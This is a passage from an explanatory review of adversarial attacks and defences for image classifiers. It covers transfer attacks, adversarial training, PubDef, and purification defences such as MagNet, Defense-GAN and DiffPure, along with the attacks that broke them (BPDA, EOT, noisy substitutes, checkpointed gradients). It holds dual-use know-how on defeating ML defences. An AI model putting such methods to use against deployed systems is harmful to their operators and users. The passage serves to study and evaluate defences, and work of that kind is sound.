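One-step training with a good random start therefore gives real white-box robustness with little compute, but it is fragile. Wong and colleagues note that the wrong learning rate or number of training rounds can also cause the collapse. They suggest checking accuracy under PGD during training and stopping when it drops. They tested only white-box attacks, so their results don't show how often transferred examples would fool a collapsed network.

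### Training on other networks' examples

Tramèr and colleagues' solution, ensemble adversarial training, uses the network being trained to generate the adversarial examples for some batches and fixed, previously trained networks to generate them for others. The network being trained can't weaken the fixed networks' examples by distorting its own gradients, so it has to learn to classify them.

They then tested the trained models on examples made with five kinds of attack on three networks that had played no part in training. The table gives each target's error rate under the most successful attack.

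| Training | Inception v3, clean | Inception v3, transferred | Inception ResNet v2, clean | Inception ResNet v2, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Own one-step examples | 22.0% | 40.8% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble | 23.6% | 34.0% | 20.2% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training cut the extra errors caused by transfer to about ten percentage points on Inception v3 and seven on Inception ResNet v2. It didn't protect against white-box attackers, whose random-start attacks still worked about as well as before.

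The method's theoretical guarantee covers only future attacks that are not much stronger on average than those used in training. None of the five test attacks used the momentum or image transformations that greatly improved transfer in later work.

A 2017 competition tested the networks against a wider range of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 won the first round with 95.3% accuracy, on images chosen to be easy. They then published the network, so other teams could attack it directly. The defence that won the final round, a method for removing adversarial noise, averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the published network, and it was at least 53.6% accurate against every attack submitted.

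### Training on many-step examples

A defender can also avoid the weaknesses of one-step training by computing a stronger attack at each training step. *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks* (Chang, He and Li, 2018) compares one-step training with many-step training, which used 30 gradient steps per example, on MNIST with an epsilon of 0.3. The table gives accuracy, and all networks were trained on ordinary labels.

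| Attack | FGSM training | Many-step training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 97.7% | 95.2% |
| Ten steps, white-box | 8.6% | 93.4% |
| Thirty steps, made on an undefended network | 90.8% | 96.7% |

The FGSM-trained network had almost no defence against the ten-step white-box attack, but it resisted most transferred examples. This partly supports Papernot and colleagues' optimism about training with a large epsilon, at least for digits. Many-step training defended better against both white-box and transferred many-step attacks. It was much less effective on photographs of house numbers, where accuracy under a ten-step white-box attack with a budget of 24/255 was 32.3%, compared with 4.6% for FGSM training.

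*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, November 2025) tested how well more recent defences resist transfer by running nine attacks on 181 public networks. The defended networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives average error rates for attacks made with a defended substitute of middling robustness.

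| Target | Substitute | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | No attack | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Undefended | Undefended | 77.4% | 57.4% |
| Defended | No attack | 12.3% | 28.3% |
| Defended | Undefended | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| Defended | Defended | 21.3% | 32.6% |

Attacks from undefended substitutes raised the defended networks' error by only two or three percentage points. Attacks from defended substitutes were more effective, and the strongest produced error rates of 29.5% on CIFAR-10 and 36.4% on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier studies seriously underestimated the danger to defended targets because they used only undefended substitutes. The defended networks still classified most images correctly, but the perturbation budgets were at most half the 16/255 common in transfer research.

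### Defences designed to block transfer

Hosseini and colleagues gave the classifier an extra "NULL" class for inputs that look altered. They first measured what share of validation images an attacker could get misclassified by changing a given number of pixels. If the share was 30%, they trained the network to assign a 30% NULL probability to examples with that many changed pixels. The network therefore keeps the original label when the changes are small and rejects the input when they are large.

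In their tests, no transferred example fooled the digit classifier, and fewer than 10% of those limited by the max norm fooled a traffic-sign classifier. Accuracy on clean images remained above 97% for both. Querying the target didn't help the attacker much, because the target labelled most of the altered images NULL. But the attacker's substitutes started from only 100 digits or 150 signs, and the max-norm attack was plain FGSM, so these results are weak evidence about stronger attackers. Rejection also counted as a success for the defence, which makes sense only where a person can check the rejected inputs.

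*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defends against attackers who use public models as substitutes and can't train their own. Like ensemble adversarial training, it trains on adversarial examples made from other networks, but it makes all of them from public models, using PGD. The public models include one with ordinary training, one or two with adversarial training, and one trained to handle corrupted images. The defender can make the examples in advance, so training takes about half as long as standard many-step adversarial training.

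Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods to make 264 attacks. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the most successful of these attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best many-step adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
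| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was much more robust to these attacks than many-step training and lost very little clean accuracy. It had trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, so the protection extended to substitutes and attack methods not used in its training. The choice of public models mattered, since leaving out the one trained on corrupted images lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack by 31.7 points.

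The protection depends on the attacker staying within the assumed limits. PGD with access to the weights reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. An attack that could query the CIFAR-10 classifier for scores 1,000 times per image reduced accuracy to 8.8%, although adding random noise as a further defence raised this to 79.8%. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute, perhaps by using the target to label images. They tested PubDef in 2023, before OPS and other recent attacks that transfer much better.

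Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a company could gain some protection by hiding whether its model is defended, since attackers do best with a substitute that matches the target in this respect. They used game theory to estimate how much disclosing this would lower accuracy. For individual attacks, the loss was between zero and about one percentage point. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, it was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. These losses are too small to be a strong argument for secrecy, though the analysis covers only disclosure of whether a defence exists, not of its details.

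## How do defences that reconstruct the input work, and how did they score?

In input reconstruction, also called purification, the defender trains a second model on ordinary images, uses it to produce a clean version of each input image, and gives the classifier only that version. This can protect an existing classifier without changing it, and it isn't tied to one attack because the second model never trains on adversarial examples.

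### Why a perturbation might get lost

Reconstruction relies on the idea that natural images lie near a surface with few dimensions. A model trained on digits learns to produce images on or near that surface. An ordinary digit is already close to the surface, so reconstruction should barely change it. FGSM noise does not resemble anything the model has learned to produce, so reconstruction should remove most of it.

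A simplified calculation shows how much of a perturbation might remain after reconstruction. Suppose the images the model can produce formed a flat surface with 100 dimensions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, and reconstruction replaced each input with the nearest point on that surface. A perturbation in a random direction would keep about 100/784, or 13%, of its squared length, and so 36% of its length. A change of 0.3 to every pixel has an L2 length of 8.4, so about 3.0 would remain.

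But adversarial perturbations don't point in random directions. Any part of a perturbation that makes a 4 look more like a real 9 lies along the surface, so reconstruction keeps it.

### MagNet

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output through an internal representation. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders trained on ordinary images. A "reformer" handles small perturbations by passing each image through an autoencoder and giving the copy to the classifier. A "detector" handles large perturbations by rejecting images that an autoencoder copies badly.

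The detector measures the reconstruction error, the distance between an image x and its copy:

E(x) = ‖x − copy of x‖

The detector rejects an image if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation digits.

The CIFAR-10 defence also used detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for the image with those for its reconstructed copy. A perturbation too small to cause much reconstruction error can still change these probabilities a great deal. The detectors divide the classifier's scores by 10 or 40 before the softmax, because a very confident classifier might otherwise give almost the same probabilities to both versions.

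The table shows accuracy under FGSM, with pixels on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Images | Epsilon | No defence | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |

These figures count a rejected adversarial example as a correct answer. On clean CIFAR-10 images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%, so the near-perfect scores under attack must come largely from rejections. Meng and Chen use "blackbox" for an attacker who has the classifier's weights but doesn't know the defence's parameters, so the attacks weren't transferred from a substitute.

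MagNet's designers expected it to fail against an attacker who knew everything about the defence, so they trained eight different autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and picked one at random as the reformer. They tested this with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a very small perturbation that fools the classifier. Examples made through one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about zero when MagNet used that autoencoder, but accuracy stayed above 90% when it used another. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%, which is what you would expect if the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight.

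This may overstate the benefit of random choice. The attack ran at its lowest confidence setting, so it stopped as soon as an image crossed the decision boundary. The 2013 experiments had shown that such minimal perturbations transfer poorly.

### Defense-GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. Samangouei and colleagues trained a GAN on the classifier's training images, without their labels, and used its generator to clean inputs. Defense-GAN processes an image x as follows:

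1. Pick R random starting values of z.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent to reduce the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Keep the z whose generated image is closest to x.
4. Give that generated image to the classifier in place of x.

MagNet's autoencoder computes its copy directly from the altered image, so some noise can pass through. Defense-GAN uses the altered image just to guide its search, and the classifier receives only images that the generator can produce. The search is slow by comparison, taking about 0.7 seconds per image with 200 steps and ten starts on the graphics card the researchers used.

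Samangouei and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a large enough generator, trained under ideal conditions, can reproduce natural images almost exactly. Reconstruction should therefore change clean images very little. The result doesn't cover adversarial noise, so the researchers present the idea that reconstruction removes it as a hypothesis to test.

### Using the generator as the classifier

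A generator can also replace the classifier altogether. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, used a conditional generator, which takes a class label c as well as z. For each class, they searched for the z that minimises

‖G(z, c) − x‖ − β · log P(z)

and then chose the class with the lowest result. If the closest "7" that the generator can draw is nearer to the image than any other digit it can draw, the prediction is 7. The second term favours values of z that were common in the generator's training. Without it, accuracy on clean MNIST digits fell from 97.5% to 86.7%, probably because unusual values of z let the generator draw odd shapes that resemble the wrong digit.

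Alirezaei and Tasdizen argue that an ordinary classifier is fragile because it maps many pixel values to a few scores, so small changes to many pixels can add up. Their method doesn't use this mapping, but it must repeat its search for every class. Taking 200 gradient steps from each of ten starts for each of ten classes requires 20,000 steps per image, compared with 2,000 for Defense-GAN. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would require two million.

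### Adding noise, then removing it

According to *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024), the field had largely moved from GANs to diffusion models by then. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into random noise. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which runs only part of this process. It first adds noise to the adversarial image x_adv:

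x_noisy = √α · x_adv + √(1 − α) · random normal noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. The value of α depends on the stopping time t*, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). If α is 0.9, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. An adversarial change of 8/255 becomes at most 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models usually use, so the noise overwhelms it.

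Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images steadily closer together. They also derived an upper limit on how far a purified image can be from the clean original:

size of the perturbation + two terms that grow with t*

This limit explains why too much noise is harmful. It doesn't prove that DiffPure removes the perturbation, because the first term stays the same however much noise the method adds. The evidence for removal comes mainly from experiments.

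In tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the attacker had full access to the defence. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure was 70.6% accurate, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, it was 40.9% accurate, compared with 37.9%. Each test used 512 images. DiffPure was also more robust across different kinds of perturbation. When the attacker warped the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly, a CIFAR-10 network trained against max-norm attacks fell to 4.8% accuracy, while DiffPure was 55.0% accurate.

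Much of DiffPure's robustness seems to depend on randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with a deterministic version, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They suggest that a predictable defence is easier to exploit. If so, these scores reflect how hard DiffPure is to attack as well as how thoroughly it cleans the image.

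### How much detail to give up

A reconstruction that follows the input too closely copies the perturbation, but a looser one may lose details such as the stroke that separates a 4 from a 9. In Defense-GAN, the number of gradient steps controls how closely the reconstruction follows the input. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with ten random starts, for clean images and for FGSM examples transferred from a substitute at an epsilon of 0.3.

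| Gradient steps (L) | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

With few steps, the generated digit matches the input poorly, so the classifier makes mistakes even without an attack. Clean accuracy keeps improving up to 1,600 steps, but accuracy under attack peaks earlier because a long search starts to reproduce the noise.

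The number of random starts mattered even more, because a search from one starting point can get stuck on a poor match, such as a different digit. With 100 steps, a single start gave 70.4% accuracy on clean images and 53.3% under attack, while 20 starts gave 99.7% and 94.6%. Extra starts can run in parallel, so they add less time than extra steps.

DiffPure's stopping time involves the same trade-off. Clean accuracy fell steadily as Nie and colleagues added more noise, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. *LightPure* (2024), which adapts the method for mobile phones, puts the useful range at 7.5% to 15% of the full noising process, depending on the images.

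The best setting also depends on the attack. DiffPure needed twice as much diffusion time against warped images as against max-norm perturbations. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to choose without knowing the attack. This weakens the claim that such defences make no assumptions about the attacker.

Later methods are designed to add more noise without losing the image's content. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) steers the denoising towards the input image and repeats the process, so that later passes can remove what earlier ones missed. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes a more extreme version that starts from pure noise and relies on the guidance alone. Because the guidance comes from the adversarial image, strong guidance could bring back some of the perturbation.

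*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (July 2026) covers systems that recognise people by voice. It trains a model to choose noise that helps the task instead of using fixed random noise. It also makes the denoising step optional, which could avoid the slowest part of diffusion purification.

### Defense-GAN's black-box test

Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN against an attacker who trains a substitute by the method of Papernot and colleagues. For MNIST, the test had these steps:

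1. Train the target classifier and the GAN on 50,000 of the training images, and keep the other 10,000 for validation.
2. Give the attacker 150 of the 10,000 test images.
3. Let the attacker make more images from these, label them with the target classifier and train a substitute on the result.
4. Run FGSM on the substitute, with an epsilon of 0.3, to alter the other 9,850 test images.
5. Send the altered images to the target with and without each defence, and measure its accuracy.

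The experiments paired four target architectures, A to D, with two substitute architectures, B and E, giving eight pairs. A, B and C are convolutional. D and E each have two fully connected hidden layers of 200 units and differ only in that D uses dropout.

Samangouei and colleagues write that the target classifier labelled the attacker's images in step 3, but they don't say, in the paper or in the instructions published with their code, whether Defense-GAN reconstructed those images first. They describe Defense-GAN as a separate step before the classifier, so "the target classifier" most naturally means the undefended network.

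A real attacker who queried a protected service would get labels from the reconstruction and the classifier together, so a substitute trained on those labels would learn where the whole system separates 4s from 9s. If the labels in the test came from the classifier alone, the substitute was copying a different system from the one being attacked, and the results probably overstate how well Defense-GAN works. But the choice may have made little difference, since the two systems agree on most clean digits.

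### Results on digits

The table shows accuracy for four of the eight pairs, with the target named before the substitute. The clean figures are for the undefended classifier. Adversarial training used FGSM examples with the same epsilon as the attack.

| Pair | Clean | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 99.7% | 63.4% | 93.1% | 69.4% | 96.5% |
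| B/B | 96.2% | 28.2% | 90.6% | 56.9% | 20.9% |
| C/E | 99.6% | 80.5% | 92.2% | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| D/E | 99.2% | 39.3% | 91.6% | 60.7% | 76.8% |

The Defense-GAN figures are for classifiers trained on reconstructed images. Training on the original images instead changed the figures by less than one percentage point, which supports the claim that Defense-GAN can protect an existing classifier without retraining it.

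Defense-GAN was the most consistent defence. Its accuracy across all eight pairs ranged from 88.4% to 93.6%, while accuracy without a defence ranged from 21.3% to 80.5%. It removed most of the damage, but the error rate for A/B was still 6.9%, compared with 0.3% for the undefended classifier on clean digits.

Adversarial training did better than Defense-GAN in four pairs and worse in the other four. Its average was lower mainly because of target B, where accuracy was 20.9% against one substitute and 11.2% against the other, both below the undefended figures. This looks more like a failed training run than a weakness of the method, because the same network classified only 6.0% of white-box FGSM examples correctly even though it had trained on that attack. The digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained at 0.3 resisted transferred examples far better.

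Training with the wrong epsilon gave erratic results. With an epsilon of 0.15 in training, network A correctly classified 93.3% of the examples from substitute E but 62.2% of those from substitute B, which was slightly worse than with no defence.

The comparison is also unfavourable to MagNet, whose accuracy for C/E was about 13 points lower than with no defence. Samangouei and colleagues describe a reformer for it but mention no detector, and MagNet relies on its detectors for large perturbations. An epsilon of 0.3 is at least 30 times the size of the FGSM perturbations in MagNet's own MNIST tests. The results therefore show that an autoencoder alone performs badly against large perturbations, but they are weak evidence about the full defence.

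Alirezaei and Tasdizen ran a similar test on their conditional generator, giving the attacker 160 images. Accuracy on MNIST was 96.1% against substitute B and 95.6% against E, compared with 93.1% and 91.4% for Defense-GAN, as reported in its original paper. The attack lowered their method's accuracy by less than two points, but its clean accuracy was only 97.5%. The substitutes were also trained to copy a different kind of classifier, so some of the difference between the two defences may reflect how well the substitutes copied it.

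### Smaller perturbations and harder images

Reconstruction was much less successful on Fashion-MNIST. For the A/B pair, Defense-GAN raised accuracy from 51.3% to only 58.6%. MagNet reached 54.0% and adversarial training reached 73.9%. Adversarial training beat Defense-GAN in six of the eight pairs.

Samangouei and colleagues blame the large epsilon, which makes some of the clothes hard even for people to recognise. An image that people can't classify isn't an adversarial example by the usual definition, so part of this attack is just damage to the picture. Clothing is probably also harder for a generator to reproduce, because details such as a collar or a sleeve can decide the class.

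They repeated the test at smaller epsilons, with model F (model B without dropout) as the target and model E as the substitute. Defense-GAN ran 400 steps from each of ten starts, and the table gives its accuracy.

| Epsilon | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 93.1% | 51.3% |

The published table has no figures for the undefended classifier at these settings, so the defence may have contributed little to the high accuracy at an epsilon of 0.1. When Papernot and colleagues attacked their own digit classifier, only about 22% of the adversarial examples transferred, even at an epsilon of 0.25.

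Conditional inversion did much better than Defense-GAN on Fashion-MNIST, with an accuracy of 77.6% against substitute B and 72.1% against substitute E. Its clean accuracy was again lower, at 84.5% compared with 93.5% for classifier A. Generating the closest image for each type of garment and choosing the best match seems to tolerate noise better than generating one image and classifying it with a separate network.

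Some of Defense-GAN's Fashion-MNIST figures are hard to explain. With 1,600 steps, it reached 96.4% clean accuracy with target F. Without reconstruction, classifier B, which differs from F only in using dropout, was 74.7% accurate, and the best undefended classifier in the main test was 93.5% accurate. Reconstruction can't add information about the original garment, so a gain this large must come from something else, such as a difference in training.

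### Detecting an attack from the reconstruction error

Defense-GAN's search also produces a number that can reveal an attack. If even the best match is far from the input, the input probably isn't an ordinary image. Samangouei and colleagues flag an attack when

‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ

where z* is the best z found and θ is a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

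Detection worked well on FGSM examples when the search used many steps and starts. A short search leaves a large reconstruction error even on clean images, which makes them look suspicious. Detection became difficult when the perturbations were very small and the defender wanted few false alarms. When every pixel moves by epsilon, the squared length of the perturbation is 784 × epsilon², which is 70.6 at an epsilon of 0.3 but only 7.8 at 0.1. The error on clean images doesn't shrink with epsilon, so smaller perturbations are harder to distinguish from it.

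FGSM is easy to detect from its reconstruction error because it moves nearly every pixel by the full budget. An attack that changes fewer pixels, or changes most of them by less, can have the same max norm and a much smaller reconstruction error. Detection also rejects the image without classifying it, like the NULL class that Hosseini and colleagues used.

### What a test with FGSM alone can measure

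Defense-GAN's black-box results show that it removes much of the effect of one-step noise made on small substitute models, at least for digits. Its accuracy against black-box attackers in general can be no higher than in these tests, since attackers can choose FGSM or something better, but the results don't show how much further a better attack would lower it.

FGSM noise may be unusually easy for a generator to remove, because no digit contains a pattern like it. The attacker in this test also did not try to find a perturbation that would survive reconstruction. A perturbation that changed the shape of a stroke might still fool the classifier after the generator had redrawn the digit.

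Using more steps on the substitute doesn't necessarily make the test harder, because many-step attacks often transfer less well than FGSM. Alirezaei and Tasdizen tried transferred PGD examples on 1,500 digits, and their classifier was 95.8% accurate at an epsilon of 0.3 and 94.9% at 0.4. An attack that includes the reconstruction would be a more informative test. Samangouei and colleagues reported high accuracy for Defense-GAN in their own white-box tests, but Alirezaei and Tasdizen give its accuracy on MNIST as 55% against an attack that approximates the gradient through its search.

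## Do reconstruction defences hold when the attack takes them into account?

Some reconstruction defences fail almost completely against an attacker who plans for them, while others keep part of their accuracy. Defense-GAN's own results were an early sign that its first tests were too weak. Samangouei and colleagues also ran white-box attacks, in which the attacker knew the classifier, the generator and the random starting points of the search. The table gives accuracy on MNIST with an epsilon of 0.3.

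| Classifier | White-box FGSM, no defence | White-box FGSM, Defense-GAN | FGSM from substitute B, Defense-GAN | FGSM from substitute E, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.7% | 98.8% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| B | 2.2% | 95.6% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| C | 33.1% | 98.9% | 93.6% | 92.2% |
| D | 3.8% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 91.6% |

In all eight comparisons, the white-box attack lowered accuracy less than the attack from a substitute model. As with one-step adversarial training, this is a sign of gradient masking. The white-box attack missed some adversarial examples, so classifier A's true accuracy under white-box attack is at most 91.4%.

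Carlini and Wagner's attack did no better, leaving classifier A at 98.9% accuracy. The attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and with a large enough change it should fool any classifier, since it could redraw a 4 as a 9.

Samangouei and colleagues concluded that the search itself makes Defense-GAN resilient. They noted that classifier A scored 98.8% with 200 search steps but 94.7% with 25. However, a short search also lowers accuracy on clean digits, so the lower score may have little to do with the attack.

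MagNet's autoencoder collapsed in the same white-box test, to 19.1% for classifier A. The autoencoder runs only once, so backpropagation passes straight through it.

### Why the search hides the gradient

To attack Defense-GAN with exact gradients, the attacker has to know how the reconstruction changes when a pixel changes. The search updates z over and over:

z_new = z − η · (slope of ‖G(z) − x‖² at z)

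where η is the step size. Each z depends on the one before, so the attacker has to follow the effect of the pixel back through every step. If z were a single number, each step would multiply the effect of the earlier steps by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the squared distance at that point. Over 200 steps, a factor of 1.05 grows to about 17,000 and a factor of 0.95 shrinks to about 0.00004. The ten random starts add another difficulty. A small change to the image can make a different start win, and the reconstruction then jumps in a way that no gradient predicts.

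*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven of them, including Defense-GAN, depended on gradient masking. The masking came from operations with no useful gradient, randomness, and long chains of computation like Defense-GAN's.

### Using an approximate gradient

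The main remedy of Athalye and colleagues is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In its simplest form, each step of the attack works like this:

1. Run the real defence g on the current image x to get g(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at g(x).
3. Move x along that gradient, as if the defence had not been there.

This works because a reconstruction g(x) is supposed to be close to its input x, so a small change in x should produce roughly the same change in g(x).

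Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the three-pixel classifier. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the exact gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't change the image. BPDA ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, so it gets the usual signs. With an epsilon of 0.2, it changes (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1). Rounding doesn't change those values, and the classifier misclassifies the image.

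The approximate gradient is slightly off at every iteration, so the attack usually needs more iterations. The attack also has to run the real defence in step 1. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation there as well made attacks far weaker or useless.

Against defences that make random choices, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several runs of the defence before each step.

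### MagNet and APE-GAN

MagNet's designers claimed security only against an attacker who has the classifier's weights but not the defence's. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, kept to that rule. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for an altered image x′ that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (classifier loss, summed over reformers) + d · (detector loss, summed over detectors)

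The adversarial image had to get past all of the attacker's detectors and still be classified as the chosen wrong class after passing through any of the attacker's reformers. The attacker made these detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. The attacker also required the wrong class to win by a margin, which the attack in MagNet's own test of random choice did not.

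APE-GAN uses a generator that turns an altered image into a clean one in a single pass. Carlini and Wagner attacked it using ordinary gradients through the generator. For each defence, the table covers the first 1,000 test images, with a randomly chosen target class for each image.

| Defence | Images | Success | Mean L2 distance, no defence | Mean L2 distance, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
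| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

These attacks had no fixed limit on perturbation size, so the distances matter more than the success rates. Perturbations had to be 37% longer on digits and 50% longer on CIFAR-10 to defeat MagNet. The increase is real but small. The average length on digits, 2.25, is still below the 2.83 that separated the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison.

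APE-GAN's generator produced reconstructions about 35% farther from the original digits than the adversarial digits were, because it darkened faint lines that the attack had added.

The attack on MagNet was a transfer attack, and it worked because the attacker's substitute included a copy of the defence. The substitutes in the Defense-GAN tests imitated only a classifier.

### Defense-GAN: a partial break

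Athalye and colleagues tried two attacks on Defense-GAN, both on MNIST. The first looked for adversarial examples among the images that the generator can draw, by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

This needs a gradient through the generator only once, so the long search does not prevent it. The attack found an adversarial example for every image, at an average L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce digits that the classifier labels differently from a person. A defence that always found the closest image the generator can produce would leave these examples unchanged.

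Defense-GAN's search is inexact and doesn't always find the closest image. When it received these examples, it settled on other images nearby, which is why the attack failed.

The second attack used BPDA and reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%, with successful perturbations up to an L2 length of about 4.0. This is well short of a complete break; by comparison, Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend, a similar defence with a different image model, from a claimed 46% accuracy to 9% on CIFAR-10. But 55% is still far below the 88% to 94% that Defense-GAN scored under transferred FGSM, even though those perturbations could be larger, with an L2 length of up to 8.4 before clipping.

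### Substitutes trained on noisy images

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked Defense-GAN without access to its parameters. Their attacker could send images and see the logits and whether the defence had flagged each image. They added seven levels of random noise to the MNIST test images, recorded the defended system's logits, and trained four substitutes to reproduce them. From the noisy copies, a substitute learns how the target's logits change around each image, even where the label stays the same.

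The attack succeeded on 12 of 15 images (80%), at a mean L2 distance of 4.00. The researchers tried only 15 because each query to Defense-GAN was so slow, and a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate from about 52% to 96%. The researchers suspected that the generator had removed much of the added noise, which left the substitutes little to learn from.

Their second attack was simpler and worked better. They trained a substitute on noisy digits with the correct labels and never queried Defense-GAN during training. The attack succeeded on all of the first 100 images that the defended classifier had labelled correctly, at a mean distance of 3.23. They counted an example as a success only if it fooled Defense-GAN three times in a row. None of the examples triggered the detector, although its threshold was lenient because they had set it to accept every correctly classified clean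 digit.

The attack did not rely on transfer alone, because the attacker checked candidates against Defense-GAN while making each example, starting with a faster version of the defence that used 30 steps and one start. The perturbations were also large compared with the distance between the closest 4 and 9. Even so, the result suggests that an attacker could push accuracy below the 55% from BPDA. A plausible reason is that a substitute trained on heavy noise responds little to faint patterns, so fooling it requires changing the strokes, and those changes survive reconstruction.

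### The case for the defenders

Defenders had three main answers to such attacks. One, from Samangouei and colleagues, was that computing gradients through Defense-GAN takes too much computation as the search gets longer. Athalye and colleagues replied that a defence isn't more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. BPDA also avoids most of that computation.

Another answer is that a real attacker knows less about the defence. The designers of one that rebuilds images from patches of clean images told Athalye and colleagues that their defence might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it chose the patches. That is reasonable, but the MagNet attack shows that an attacker can sometimes make up for missing parameters by training a copy of the defence.

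The third is to combine defences. According to Athalye and colleagues, a team that had independently developed a defence nearly identical to Defense-GAN found the same weakness and added adversarial training to reduce it. However, combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

### Why diffusion purification was hard to test

The same questions apply to DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. An attack that backpropagates through DiffPure can need a lot of memory, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives an example in which five steps of a 2 GB model take up to 25 GB, and DiffPure uses dozens of steps.

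Du, Hill and Cai (2026) report in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method to deal with this, which needs little memory but gives only approximate gradients. Many other defenders used BPDA. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that most of them considered it the strongest white-box attack available, and questions whether it was.

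BPDA is a poor choice for attacking diffusion purifiers. It assumes that the defence returns something close to its input, which is roughly true of blurring or JPEG compression. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that diffusion purifiers make much larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximate gradient does not match what the defence does.

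Du and colleagues computed exact gradients by checkpointing. During the forward pass, their program saves each intermediate image and its random noise outside the graphics card's memory. During the backward pass, it recomputes one step at a time from the saved image and passes that step's gradient to the step before it. In their test on a related defence, memory use stayed constant and the time doubled, while ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

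### Randomness and repeated runs

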